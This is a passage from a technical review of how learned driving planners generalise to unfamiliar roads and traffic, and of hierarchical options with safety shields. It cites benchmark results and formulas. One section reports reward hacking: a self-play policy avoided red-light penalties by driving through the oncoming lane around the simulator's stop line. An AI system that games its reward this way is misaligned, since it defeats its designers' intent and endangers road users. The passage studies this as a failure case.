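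PlanT 2.0's score fell from a perfect 100 on familiar roadworks to 0 when Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the traffic cones but left the large warning sign in the lane. TransFuser++ relied on a different cue, and its score at roadworks fell from 33 to 0 when the warning sign was missing. These scores are the harmonic mean of the success rate and CARLA's driving score. Neither system had learned the general rule that a car can't drive through a solid object. An agent that has crashed into many things during training should have a better chance of learning that rule, since the penalty is the same whatever it hits. But if every obstacle in its training is a car or a cone, reinforcement learning could also teach it to rely on such cues.

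The size of the loss depended on the kind of change. Gerstenecker and colleagues analysed the four systems that had done best on the familiar routes (HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0). Their scores fell by only about 4% on average when the change was irrelevant to the car, such as a crowd on the pavement, although PlanT 2.0 swerved around a mailbox that wasn't in its way. Scores fell by 7% when the car had to brake for something that looked unusual, and by 34% when it had to steer around an unfamiliar obstacle. They fell by 54% on average when the situation called for a manoeuvre the systems had rarely or never seen, such as waiting in front of a completely blocked road. One such test placed a wall across the road with a life-size photograph of a road on it. All four systems went from nearly perfect scores to zero, including TransFuser++, which has a lidar that measures distance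 and should have detected the wall despite the picture.

The 54% probably overstates the effect of unfamiliarity. In the pairs that test blocked roads or pedestrians walking along the lane, the road on the familiar route is empty, so the changed route is harder as well as new. The success of the hand-written rules doesn't rule this out, because Gerstenecker and colleagues wrote some of them for these very situations. Comparisons that swap one hazard for another isolate the effect of unfamiliarity better. In one, CARLA's standard version has an emergency vehicle take the right of way at a junction. When an ordinary car did the same thing, SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 collided noticeably more often, apparently because they had learned that only emergency vehicles break the rules.

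### One city's policies in another simulator

Sisask and colleagues give the most detailed account of what goes wrong with reinforcement learning agents. They trained policies in self-play on 436 km of lanes in Tartu and then tested them in CARLA without further training. They compared two networks of similar size, each trained for 8 to 10 days on one graphics processor. The Deep Sets network condenses the surrounding objects into a short summary and has a memory of earlier steps. The Transformer relates every object to every other and uses only the current step. Because it runs more slowly, it trained on 57 years of driving, compared with 630 for Deep Sets.

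The table shows their results on three sets of CARLA routes, and those of Gigaflow, an earlier self-play system with a network about ten times as large. The driving score combines the share of the route that the car completes with an infraction factor, which starts at 1 and falls with each violation.

| Routes | Policy | Driving score | Route completed (%) | Infraction factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
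| Leaderboard 1.0 | Deep Sets | 30 | 56 | 0.60 |
| | Transformer | 29 | 84 | 0.41 |
| | Gigaflow | 93 | 97 | 0.95 |
| LAV | Deep Sets | 27 | 52 | 0.62 |
| | Transformer | 17 | 80 | 0.34 |
| | Gigaflow | 99 | 99 | 1.00 |
| Longest6 | Deep Sets | 18 | 36 | 0.62 |
| | Transformer | 23 | 67 | 0.44 |
| | Gigaflow | 92 | 99 | 0.93 |

The gap between 29 and 93 on the Leaderboard 1.0 routes is an imperfect measure of how badly self-play copes with new roads, because Gigaflow had trained on CARLA maps and the roads were much more familiar to it than to the Tartu policies. Despite scoring 29, the Transformer hit other vehicles less than a third as often as Gigaflow did on those routes. Over all three sets of routes, each driven three times, it was involved in 15 collisions with vehicles and one with a pedestrian, who had appeared on the road just in front of the car.

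Five of the 15 collisions were not the policy's fault. In three, another car hit its car from behind, in one a car came at it on the wrong side of the road, and in one the route began with the vehicles already touching. Of the other ten, five were sideswipes, three happened in the oncoming lane while the policy was passing another vehicle, and two happened at four-way stops where the policy failed to yield.

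The Transformer lost far more points on traffic rules. Sisask and colleagues reviewed 110 of its red-light violations and attributed about 84% to CARLA's stricter rule for cars that have already crossed the line when the light changes. In the other 16%, the policy moved into the oncoming lane and drove through on red. This manoeuvre exploits a loophole in the simulator for Tartu, which represents a red light as a coloured line across the lane entering the junction and penalises only cars that touch it. A car in the oncoming lane can go round the end of the line.

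This is reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the reward's designers did not intend. It is not really a failure to generalise, since the same trick would have avoided the penalty in Tartu. The test in CARLA exposed the fault, which the training score could not show because the fault was in the score itself. It remains unexplained why Gigaflow almost never ran a red light, even though its traffic-light penalty was very similar, as far as Sisask and colleagues could tell.

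The stop-sign violations were similar, since training had treated every stop sign as a yield sign, with no penalty for crossing the line. Of the 117 stop-sign violations that Sisask and colleagues watched, 62% happened when the car had nobody to yield to. In another 24%, the policy stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, it didn't stop and created a dangerous situation. Counting these and the red lights it avoided by driving through the oncoming lane, about 34 of the 227 violations, or 15%, were clearly dangerous. Most of the others broke rules the policy hadn't been taught. They would still matter on a real road, where other drivers expect a car to stop at a stop sign.

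Tests on the Tartu map confirm that the policy negotiates with other cars instead of following right-of-way rules. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a stop line. There were no collisions, but in 59% of the encounters the car on the main road gave way even though it had right of way. When they hid the stop lines from the policy, the outcome changed in only one encounter. This works as long as both cars run the same policy. A human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait, and the tests did not cover that case.

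The policy treated pedestrians inconsistently. It stopped for 39% of those waiting at a crosswalk. When a pedestrian was already crossing, it stopped in 14% of cases, steered behind the pedestrian in 71% and cut across in front in 15%. The reward includes nothing for yielding to pedestrians, and those in training walked along fixed paths whatever the cars did, so training encouraged the policy to treat people as moving obstacles to drive around. The policy did better where following the rules also helped it earn reward. In 128 cases where it had to change lanes to make a turn, it turned from the wrong lane only once, although it often changed lanes for a left turn just one to three seconds before turning.

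Two problems had less to do with rules. In 45% of the CARLA runs, the policies left the planned route, often because stopped cars blocked the way to the next waypoint. In 17% they got stuck. Policies trained without the hidden variation in steering and acceleration could hardly drive in CARLA at all, because a car there responds to its controls in a more complicated way than in the Tartu simulator. Gigaflow had varied its vehicles in a similar way but gave the policy the factors as input. The hidden variation was only 10% either way, so its large effect is striking, although Sisask and colleagues don't report scores for the policies trained without it.

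### The same roads with other drivers

Sisask and colleagues also ran their policies on recorded Waymo scenes in which IDM controlled the other cars. The Transformer collided in 2.20% of scenes and Gigaflow in 0.43%. Of the 56 failures they examined, 20% began with another vehicle appearing right in front of the agent's car or inside it, which no driver could have avoided. But in 14% the policy hit a car that braked ahead of it or to its side, and in 11% the policy moved into another vehicle's lane and that vehicle hit it. Both patterns suggest that the policy acted as if the other driver would cooperate.

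To test this dependence directly, Distelzweig and colleagues built BehaviorBench, which keeps the roads and starting positions the same and replaces the drivers. Its scenes come from the Waymo dataset's validation set. Random1k is a random sample of 1,000 scenes, and Interactive1k contains the 1,000 that scored highest on a measure of how much the human driver had to deal with others. The score rises with the number of vehicles whose paths cross the driver's own, moments less than three seconds from a collision, braking and steering near other vehicles, nearby traffic, and route length. It is halved if the route needs no turn or lane change.

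For each scene, the score of the planner under test is

(1 − A)(1 − O) · G · (0.2·C + 0.5·L + 0.3·M).

A is 1 if the planner caused a collision, O is 1 if it left the road, and G is 1 if it reached its goal. The other terms run from 0 to 1 and measure comfort (C), how consistently the car points along its lane (L) and how close it stays to the middle (M). A scene scores zero if the planner causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its goal. The planner is not at fault for a collision if its car was stationary, or if another vehicle hit it from behind while it was not changing lanes.

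Distelzweig and colleagues ran each planner in eight kinds of traffic. In four of them, the other cars were controlled respectively by IDM, log replay, copies of a self-play PPO policy, and SMART, a model that imitates recorded human motion. The other four used the reward-conditioned policy with its aggressive, normal and cautious settings, separately and mixed. The main planner tested was the PPO policy itself, which had trained against copies of itself with a simple reward for reaching the goal and penalties for collisions and leaving the road. The team also tested SMART as a planner, along with PDM, a rule-based system that simulates 15 ways of following its lane and picks the best, but can't change lanes.

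The table gives the scores on Interactive1k, multiplied by 100. The PPO scores are averages over three training runs. PPO's collision and goal rates come from a breakdown with slightly different scores.

| Other traffic | PPO score | PPO at-fault collisions (%) | PPO reached goal (%) | PDM score | SMART score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of PPO | 59.45 | 0.5 | 96.9 | 29.23 | 33.84 |
| IDM | 45.08 | 4.0 | 80.2 | 24.11 | 28.13 |
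| SMART | 47.23 | 4.6 | 81.5 | 30.44 | 36.76 |
| Log replay | 37.07 | 21.2 | 63.7 | 20.68 | 38.29 |
| Aggressive | 46.47 | 3.6 | 79.3 | 20.76 | 23.68 |
| Normal | 42.57 | 5.0 | 73.7 | 14.02 | 18.77 |
| Cautious | 40.14 | 5.1 | 69.6 | 8.42 | 9.96 |
| Mixed styles | 42.57 | 5.0 | 73.3 | 12.69 | 14.92 |

The PPO planner did better among copies of its training partner than among any other kind of driver. It scored 59 in that familiar traffic, where it reached the goal 97% of the time and lost most of the missing points through the way it drove. Comfort averaged only 0.25, alignment with the lane 0.77 and closeness to the middle 0.63, so it would have scored only about 63 even if it had reached every goal without a collision or leaving the road. Among IDM cars its score fell to 45. Most of that decline came from failing to reach the goal, which the score alone does not show. It reached the goal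 in about 17 fewer scenes out of every 100, while at-fault collisions rose by 3.5. The other losses were mainly scenes in which it ran out of time or had a collision that the scoring did not count as its fault.

The PPO agent probably collides more among IDM cars because, although they are predictable and brake for anything in front of them, they respond only to the vehicle ahead on their own path. A copy of the PPO policy can also slow down or steer aside for a car that is about to cross its path. An agent that has always driven among such copies can cut in closely and rely on them to make room.

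The PPO planner had its worst result in log replay, with an at-fault collision rate of 21.2%, but replayed cars can't react, so the planner may not be responsible for all of these collisions. In the same replay, IDM, used as a planner, caused collisions in 3.6% of scenes, PDM in 3.1% and SMART in 8.7%, so most of the PPO planner's collisions were avoidable in principle. However, IDM and PDM reached their goals in only 12% and 21% of scenes, which suggests that they stayed safe largely by making little progress. SMART is a better comparison because it reached its goal in 46% of scenes, compared with 64% for PPO. It caused about 0.19 collisions per goal reached, compared with 0.33 for PPO.

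That comparison still favours SMART somewhat. SMART imitates human drivers and tends to be where the recorded driver was, so the replayed cars usually leave room for it. The PPO planner arrives at other times and places, so some of its extra collisions are artefacts of replay, but the rest seem to happen because it depends on other drivers yielding. In log replay, SMART scored 38.29 and PPO scored 37.07, which is too close to rank them given the standard deviation of 3.13 across the PPO training runs. Distelzweig and colleagues write that PPO scored highest of the unaided planners against every traffic agent on Interactive1k, but by their own figures this isn't true of log replay.

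The same is true of the other seven kinds of traffic, and the PPO planner was not the only one that did worse among unfamiliar drivers. SMART's at-fault collision rate was 4.3% in SMART traffic, 14.3% among IDM cars and 35.7% among cautious drivers. In cautious traffic, even PDM had a higher collision rate than PPO (6.9% compared with 5.1%). The PPO planner's very low collision rate among copies of itself is therefore a bad guide to its safety among other drivers, but the results don't show that reinforcement learning makes a planner more fragile than the alternatives do.

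On the more ordinary scenes of Random1k, the PPO planner lost its lead. Among IDM cars it scored 58.11 and PDM scored 63.91. PDM also scored higher in log replay and among the PPO and SMART drivers. PPO stayed ahead only in the four kinds of traffic from the reward-conditioned policy. The same contrast appeared in nuPlan's simulator, where Distelzweig and colleagues tested a PPO policy trained on nuPlan maps. On Val14, a set of 1,118 mostly routine scenes, the policy scored 67 and PDM scored 92. On interPlan, which has 80 hand-made difficult scenes, both scored about 42. The PPO policy made more progress along its route than PDM but often drove against the direction of traffic. Combining the two planners gave higher scores than either alone in most of these tests.

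To see whether more training would help, Distelzweig and colleagues tested the PPO policy at intervals over 100 billion training steps, or about 317 years of driving across all the cars. Its at-fault collision rate stayed close to zero among copies of itself, but was roughly ten times as high among IDM cars and showed no steady improvement. They repeated the test with a more detailed reward, which raised the fixed part of the collision penalty from 0.5 to 3 and added terms for comfort and lane-keeping, and the gap widened. A lenient collision penalty is therefore unlikely to be the main cause. A more likely cause is that the training partners all had the same policy and the same fixed reward. Varied rewards might produce a wider range of partners, as they did in Gigaflow, but Sisask and colleagues concluded that the Tartu policies, which had also trained with varied rewards, still relied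 too heavily on the cooperation of other vehicles.

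## How hierarchical agents share the weakness, and the safeguards built into them

The high-level policy of a hierarchical agent chooses whole manoeuvres, such as a lane change, whereas the self-play policies that did badly among unfamiliar drivers make a new decision at every step. Engineers can build safety checks into each manoeuvre, but the high-level policy still learns to choose between manoeuvres from a limited range of scenarios. A manoeuvre that lasts several seconds also adds a risk, because the traffic can change before it ends.

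### A lane change at both levels

An option has three parts, ⟨I, π, β⟩. The initiation set I contains the states where the agent may start the option. The option's policy π(a | s) picks the action at each step while the option runs. The termination condition β(s) is the probability that the option ends when the car reaches state s. The high-level policy Π(o | s) chooses the next option o from those whose initiation sets contain the current state s. The simplest option is a single action, which can start anywhere and always ends after one step.

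De Cooman and Suykens (2025), in *Learning to Drive Safely with Hybrid Options*, defined a set of options for highway driving. Suppose a car comes up behind a slow lorry. The high-level policy receives the car's speed and lane position and the distances and relative speeds of nearby vehicles, then estimates a value for each available option. A lane change to the left is available if the car is travelling at 3 metres per second or more, is not already centred in the target lane, and passes a safety check. If this option has the highest value, it steers the car across in about five seconds. The option ends, and the high-level policy chooses again, when the car is within 5 centimetres of the new lane's centre, its speed drops below 3 metres per second, or the safety check fails.

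The safety check requires that

min( Δx, Δx + v_L²/2b − v_F²/2b ) > Δx_safe,

where Δx is the gap between two vehicles, v_L and v_F are the speeds of the leading and following vehicles, and b is the hardest braking that either can manage. Since v²/2b is a stopping distance, the condition means that a gap of more than Δx_safe would remain if both braked as hard as they could. The check covers the path to the target lane but leaves all the other vehicles where they are now. This is a crude prediction, though the option repeats it with fresh information at every step.

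The condition also assumes that both vehicles brake equally well. With b = 6 m/s², each needs 52 metres to stop from 25 metres per second, so a gap slightly larger than Δx_safe is enough. If wet tyres limit the following car to 4 m/s², it needs 78 metres, 26 more than the condition allows for.

### What hierarchy is meant to gain

One advantage of options is that they can be reused. The same lane change works on any stretch of highway, and existing cruise control or lane-keeping systems can serve as options, so the agent need not learn to steer from scratch. Options also make the agent's behaviour easier to control. De Cooman and Suykens point out that it is hard to design a penalty for a manoeuvre that takes many steps, whereas a limit written into an option applies whenever the option runs.

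Hierarchy should also speed up learning. If a reward arrives at the end of a five-second manoeuvre, an agent without a hierarchy has to work out which of perhaps 50 steering decisions earned it, while a hierarchical agent makes only one decision. The evidence is mixed. Huang (2025), in *Goal-conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Sample-efficient and Safe Autonomous Driving at Intersections*, trained a hierarchical agent that had a success rate above 70% by episode 500, when agents without a hierarchy were still below 40%. But when De Cooman and Suykens limited an agent to one option at a time, it learned much more slowly than an agent that set its speed and lateral position directly.

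### Four ways a hierarchy can fail

In an unfamiliar scene, the high-level policy may choose the wrong manoeuvre, have no suitable manoeuvre to choose, or give the low-level policy a subgoal unlike any in its training. The agent may also choose well but be unable to revise that choice when the scene changes.

*A Safe Hierarchical Planning Framework for Complex Driving Scenarios* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2021) illustrates how much depends on the high-level choice. The study used nine controllers that planned by optimisation under explicit safety constraints, each aiming for a different speed between 0 and 9 metres per second. Once a second, a learned high-level policy chose which controller would drive. The other vehicles replayed recorded human driving. The table gives the results of 100 episodes of up to 50 seconds on each map.

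| Controller in charge | Intersection: collisions (%) | Intersection: completed (%) | Roundabout: collisions (%) | Roundabout: completed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 3 m/s | 7 | 24 | 5 | 17 |
| Always 9 m/s | 59 | 9 | 47 | 22 |
| Random choice | 36 | 17 | 32 | 28 |
| Learned choice | 10 | 85 | 8 | 91 |

All nine controllers had safety constraints, yet their collision rates at the intersection ranged from 7% to 59%. Replay makes some collisions unavoidable, but it can't explain a difference that large. Li, Sun and colleagues trained and tested a separate high-level policy on each map, so they did not measure how well a policy chooses on a new map. If a policy chose 9 metres per second at a new roundabout where 3 was right, the constraints would evidently not make up for the mistake.

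A learned low-level policy has its own training distribution, which consists of the subgoals it received in training. At a new junction, the high-level policy may set a suitable subgoal that requires a sharper turn than any of these, and the low-level policy may then steer badly. *Multi-Timescale Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Unified Behavior and Control of Autonomous Driving* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a mild form of this problem in ordinary training. Its high-level policy can instruct the low-level policy to move one lane to the left. Once the car crosses the lane marking, it is already in the target lane, so the old instruction no longer fits what the low-level policy observes. The researchers solved this by recalculating the target relative to the car at every step. This keeps the instruction consistent but gives the low-level policy no practice with unfamiliar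 targets.

The list of manoeuvres can also be too short. In De Cooman and Suykens's design, every lane change ends at the centre of a lane, so the car can't move over by half a metre to leave room for something at the edge of the road. The restriction rules out unusual manoeuvres that would help, though they see an advantage in the car never performing a strange one. Their fallback is an always-available emergency option that brakes as hard as the safety limits allow and roughly holds the car's lateral position. It lasts one step, after which the high-level policy can choose again.

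The risk of committing to a manoeuvre grows with its length. At ten steps a second, a five-second lane change takes 50 steps. If each step is safe with probability p, given that the earlier ones were, the whole manoeuvre is safe with probability p⁵⁰. That is 0.95 for p = 0.999 and 0.61 for p = 0.99.

For an agent without a hierarchy, the probabilities also multiply over any 50 steps, but the agent can react when p falls. Suppose p is 0.999 for the first 25 steps, then drops to 0.99 because a driver two lanes over starts moving into the same gap. If the agent has to finish the lane change, its probability of getting through safely is 0.999²⁵ × 0.99²⁵ ≈ 0.76. If it can turn back after half a second, returning p to 0.999, the probability is 0.999⁴⁵ × 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.91.

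### Why interrupting a manoeuvre is only a partial remedy

The obvious remedy is to let the agent abandon an option early. Sutton, Precup and Singh, who introduced the options framework in 1999, proposed interrupting option o in state s whenever

Q(s, o) < V(s),

where Q(s, o) is the expected return from continuing the option and V(s) is the expected return if the high-level policy chooses afresh. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, explains that this never lowers the expected return as long as the options themselves stay fixed. *Average-Reward Learning and Planning with Options* (2021) proves a similar result for the average reward per step, and reports an experiment in a small maze of four rooms where interruption raised it.

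Interruption causes problems in practice. *Discovering Temporal Structure* notes that an agent still learning its options may learn to end every one of them after a single step, which leaves no hierarchy. De Cooman and Suykens kept their options fixed, but when they tried interruption in some small experiments, the agents often gave up lane changes partway through. They suggest penalising the agent for each interruption. The penalty would have to be small enough not to discourage the interruptions that prevent crashes.

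The guarantee assumes correct values of Q and V, which is the more serious limitation in new situations. A driving agent has only estimates learned in its training scenarios. If no driver in training competed for the same gap, the estimates can continue to favour the lane change while the danger grows, so the agent may not interrupt it.

### Hand-written manoeuvres under a learned policy

De Cooman and Suykens compared four agents on a simulated three-lane highway. The continuous agent set its speed and lateral position directly at every step. The single-option agent ran one manoeuvre at a time, so it could not accelerate while changing lanes. The combined-option agent could run a speed option and a lane option together. The hybrid agent chose a new target speed at every step and used options only for lane changes. Some of the other cars followed custom rules, and the rest followed the Intelligent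 Driver Model (IDM) and a standard lane-change rule.

None of the four agents crashed in training or evaluation. This is little evidence that hierarchy makes driving safer, because the continuous agent did not crash either. The braking condition that limited all four agents' actions was probably the main reason none crashed. The other cars were also deterministic, which makes them easier to avoid than human drivers.

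Hierarchy made lane changes more consistent. The three agents with options took about five seconds for nearly every lane change, while the continuous agent's lane changes varied widely in length and were often too abrupt. De Cooman and Suykens call their options uninterruptible because the high-level policy can't switch to something else partway through a lane change. The option still ends itself if the braking condition fails, so the agent doesn't have to finish a manoeuvre that the condition identifies as dangerous.

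In traffic denser than any in training, the continuous and hybrid agents seemed to do better than the two agents that relied entirely on options. A plausible reason is that the option-only agents could change speed only in steps of 2 metres per second, which is coarse when gaps are small. But the differences were slight, and the test used only the best of ten trained policies for each kind of agent, with ten episodes per traffic condition.

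Abdelhamid, Vater and Ajanovic (2025) used harder tests and got less reassuring results. Their paper, *Scenario-Based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Automated Driving Decision Making*, introduced SAD-RL, in which a high-level policy chooses whether to change lanes and whether to accelerate, brake, brake hard or hold speed. A hand-written pilot carries out the choice, and a shield blocks actions it rates as likely to cause a collision or take the car off the road. The agent receives a reward for reaching its goal and a penalty for any other ending, such as a collision, timeout or standstill.

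The researchers generated three kinds of dangerous highway scenario, in which the other vehicles follow fixed paths. In type A, the car ahead brakes. In type B, a car cuts in from the next lane and then brakes. In the cut-out type, the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals another car braking. They also used scenes from highD, a dataset of drone recordings of traffic on German highways. Their main learning algorithm was Advantage Actor-Critic (A2C), a simpler relative of PPO. The table gives the percentage of test scenarios in which each agent reached its goal.

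| Agent | highD | Type A | Type B | Cut-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds its lane and speed | 92.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Untrained, acts at random | 64.0 | 53.0 | 46.0 | 24.5 |
| Trained on type A | 70.0 | 95.5 | 57.5 | 56.5 |
| Trained on type B | 68.0 | 62.5 | 69.5 | 25.5 |
| Trained on cut-out | 68.0 | 62.5 | 56.0 | 61.5 |
| Trained on highD | 88.0 | 52.0 | 61.5 | 16.0 |
| Trained on all three generated types | 70.0 | 74.5 | 65.5 | 54.0 |
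| The same types with easier cases, plus highD | 82.0 | 94.5 | 69.5 | 75.0 |

The random agent is the right baseline for judging transfer because it has the same pilot and shield as the others. Compared with this baseline, training on type A raised success on type A from 53% to 95.5%. Success rose less on new scenarios, from 46% to 57.5% on type B and from 24.5% to 56.5% on cut-outs. Some skill therefore carried over, but success on new scenarios remained far below success on familiar ones.

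The agent trained on recorded traffic from highD transferred worst to other scenarios. It did no better than chance on type A and worse than chance on cut-outs. A car that held its lane and speed reached its goal in 92% of the highD tests, more than any trained agent, so these tests rarely required the agent to act. Dangerous situations are again rare here, and a hierarchy does not make them more frequent. However, there were only 50 highD tests, so the difference between 92% and 88% is two scenarios.

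To test what the hierarchy contributed, Abdelhamid and colleagues let A2C control steering and acceleration directly. After a million steps of practice on a single type A scenario, it had never reached the goal and was leaving the road in almost every episode. With the hierarchy, A2C reached the goal in over 95% of attempts after 200,000 steps. But removing the hierarchy also removed the shield on sideways movement, so either change could explain the result. Hierarchy was also not sufficient for success, since PPO had the same manoeuvres and shield but reached the goal less than 1% of the time in the 200,000-step test.

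The tests also left out the situations in which commitment to a manoeuvre matters most. In *Towards Generalizable Automated Driving*, the thesis behind SAD-RL, Abdelhamid (2024) explains that the agent cannot make decisions while the pilot is changing lanes. The selection procedure therefore discarded scenarios that allowed 6.5 seconds or less for a second or later lane change. The reported success rates apply only to traffic that gives the agent time to finish one manoeuvre before starting the next.

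### Predicting collisions before choosing a subgoal

Huang's agent tries to avoid bad choices by predicting what would follow from each of them. Once a second, the high-level policy chooses one of 12 subgoals, which are points on the car's possible routes within about 20 metres. Before it chooses, a neural network predicts how the car and the five nearest vehicles would move over the next second for each subgoal. A geometric check then looks for overlaps between the predicted paths. The high-level policy chooses subgoals with probabilities

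softmax(l + m),

where l contains the policy's score for each subgoal, and m is −10⁸ for a subgoal with a predicted collision and 0 otherwise. The softmax function turns scores into probabilities, so a subgoal with −10⁸ added has practically no chance. A learned low-level policy then drives towards the chosen point.

Huang trained the agent on three intersection scenarios in the SMARTS simulator, one each for turning left, going straight and turning right. The tests used the same scenarios, each with 50 different traffic flows.

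| Agent | Success (%) | Collisions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DQN, no hierarchy | 22.0 | 28.7 |
| PPO, no hierarchy | 47.3 | 31.3 |
| SAC, no hierarchy | 74.0 | 10.0 |
| Hierarchy without collision prediction | 81.3 | 11.3 |
| Hierarchy, other cars predicted to keep their velocity | 88.0 | 8.7 |
| Hierarchy, prediction for other cars ignores the subgoal | 91.3 | 4.7 |
| Full system | 94.7 | 3.3 |

The hierarchical agent used PPO at both levels. Even without collision prediction, it collided about a third as often as PPO with no hierarchy, but slightly more often than SAC with no hierarchy. The prediction module reduced its collisions from 17 to 5 in 150 episodes. Most of that improvement came from a learned prediction of the other cars. Taking the subgoal into account made a difference of only two collisions, which could be chance.

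The module has limits that these tests could not reveal. It checks only one second ahead, but a car travelling at 10 metres per second needs two seconds to stop if it brakes at 5 m/s². A subgoal can therefore pass the check and still leave the car too close to avoid a crash. The predictor learned from traffic at these three intersections, so it may mispredict drivers who behave differently.

The check also fails if the module predicts a collision for all 12 subgoals. Adding the same number to every score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, so in exact arithmetic the high-level policy chooses as if there were no check. With 32-bit numbers, adding −10⁸ would round away most of the differences between the scores, making the choice close to random. The module is most likely to predict collisions for every subgoal at a crowded or unfamiliar junction, so an explicit rule to brake in that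 case would be safer.

Huang's training schedule could also give the low-level policy unfamiliar subgoals. That policy stopped learning after 500 episodes, but the collision check began to influence the choice of subgoals only after 800. The high success rate suggests that this did little harm at the training intersections.

### Ending a manoeuvre when the risk rises

Jin and colleagues let the agent drop an instruction that has become dangerous. Their high-level policy chooses a lane and a distance along it, which define a smooth curve for the car to follow. A learned low-level policy sets the steering and acceleration ten times a second. A hand-written formula gives the curve a risk score, K, which rises as points on the curve get closer to other vehicles. The formula gives more weight to the points nearest the car.

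An instruction normally lasts one second. It ends at low-level step i if

f = 1, or i = n_max, or (ηKˡ ≥ K_th and ηKʰ < K_th).

Here f = 1 means the car has crashed or left the road, and n_max is the maximum number of steps. Kʰ is the risk when the high-level policy gave the instruction, Kˡ is the risk now, and K_th is the threshold. The weight η increases during training because a strict check at the start could teach the agent to be too cautious. The last condition ends an instruction that was acceptable when the high-level policy chose it but has since become risky.

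If the risk was already above the threshold at the start, a further rise does not end the instruction early. In that case, the high-level policy has already chosen the most valuable alternative below the threshold or, if there was none, the least risky one. The low level also has its own correction. When the risk is high, it compares the learned policy's action with that of a cautious rule-based controller and picks the one with the higher estimated value.

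Jin and colleagues trained their agents in Highway-Env, a simple highway simulator, and tested them there and on highD. The table compares four of the agents.

| Agent | Highway-Env: collision rate (%) | Highway-Env: speed (m/s) | highD: collision rate (%) | highD: speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no hierarchy | 0.01 | 8.87 | 0.02 | 10.22 |
| Learned choice of manoeuvre, rule-based controller | 0.33 | 10.43 | 0.20 | 13.08 |
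| Two learned levels, no safety mechanism | 0.07 | 12.68 | 0.05 | 16.18 |
| Two learned levels with safety mechanism | 0.03 | 12.61 | 0.02 | 16.09 |

The safety mechanism more than halved the collision rate in both tests with almost no loss of speed. It combines the termination rule with the two corrections, so the improvement can't be credited to the termination rule alone. PPO without a hierarchy collided even less often in Highway-Env and equally often on highD, but it drove much more slowly, and Jin and colleagues consider it too conservative. The agent with a rule-based controller had the highest collision rate of the four, so a hand-written low level doesn't guarantee safety.

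The collision rates are hard to interpret. They can't be shares of episodes, since there were 100 test episodes and five training runs, and a single collision in 500 episodes would be 0.2%. They may be collisions per time step, in which case 0.03% would mean a collision about every five and a half minutes of driving.

The highD test used new traffic, but it was an easy test because that traffic was lighter than in training. All the agents drove faster on highD, and most collided less often. The test is therefore weak evidence about how the safety mechanism would handle more difficult traffic. An advantage of the mechanism is that its risk formula isn't learned, so it gives a close pass the same score wherever it happens. However, its safe distances and threshold may still be wrong for a city street.

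### Estimating the safety of a whole option

Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, look further ahead by estimating whether an entire option will be safe before the agent starts it. They build on probabilistic logic shields, an earlier method that checks one action at a time. A programmer writes safety rules, and a logic program uses them to calculate P(safe | s, a), the probability that action a is safe in state s. The shield then changes the policy to

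π⁺(a | s) = P(safe | s, a) π(a | s) / Σ P(safe | s, a′) π(a′ | s),

where the sum runs over all actions a′. Suppose a policy drives on with probability 0.8 and brakes with probability 0.2, and the rules give these actions a 0.5 and a 1.0 chance of being safe. The products are 0.4 and 0.2, and dividing by their sum gives new probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. An unsafe action becomes less likely, but the shield rules it out completely only if its probability of being safe is zero.

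One step is often too short a view. Accelerating towards a green light may be safe for the next tenth of a second and still leave too little room to stop when the light changes. For an option, Ascari and colleagues multiply the safety probabilities of all its steps, as in the 50-step calculation above, and average over the ways in which the option might unfold. The result satisfies the recursion

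P(safe | s, o) = E[ P(safe | s, a) · ( β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) · P(safe | s′, o) ) ],

where a is the option's next action and s′ is the state that follows. The next step has to be safe, and then either the option ends or the rest of it has to be safe too. If the next step is safe with probability 0.99, the option ends after it with probability 0.2, and the remainder would be safe with probability 0.95, the result is 0.99 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 0.95. Ascari and colleagues proved that if an option always ends within N steps, this equation has exactly one solution, and that applying it N times reaches the solution from any starting guess.

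Solving the equation directly requires knowing how the world responds to each action. The agent instead learns a critic, P̂(safe | s, o), from experience. After each step it calculates

y = P(safe | s, a) · ( β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) · P̂(safe | s′, o) )

and moves its estimate for s and o part of the way towards y. Because the rules assign a risk to every step, the critic can learn from dangerous driving that happens not to end in an accident. This eases the problem of rare accidents, provided that the rules recognise the danger and the agent sometimes visits dangerous states. The shield then uses the critic's estimates to reweight options in the same way as it reweights actions.

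Ascari and colleagues tested the method in LogiCity, a city simulated as a grid. The larger map has 43 by 43 cells and includes a military zone that the agent must never enter. In half of the episodes it is school time, and pedestrians occupy the shortest route. The agent has four options, each of which takes it to the next intersection in one direction.

When the critic learned online, alongside the policy, the agent committed 87% fewer safety violations during training than an agent with unshielded options, and 83% fewer than a Lagrangian baseline, which adjusts the weight on safety costs as it trains. With a critic trained beforehand, violations were close to zero. The agent with a one-step shield also had few violations on this map, but it never learned to reach the goal.

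The smaller map allows a better comparison with one-step shielding because both kinds of agent learned the task there. At each step, the agent had a 30% chance of being forced to repeat its previous movement, so it could not rely on turning away at the last moment. Compared with shielding single actions, shielding whole options reduced violations by 75% when the critic learned online and by 98% when the critic was trained beforehand. This supports the idea that looking further ahead matters when the vehicle doesn't respond reliably.

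The experiments were much simpler than real driving. Ascari and colleagues gave the agent its options, assumed that the safety rules were correct and used sensors without noise. They also counted violations on the maps where the agents trained. The critic receives only the agent's coordinates and whether it is school time, so its estimates would be meaningless on a different map. The one-step rules refer to what is in the neighbouring cells, so they would still apply on a new map, but the longer-term estimates would have to be learned again. A critic that received a description of the nearby road and traffic might transfer better.

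### Whether hierarchy helps in new situations

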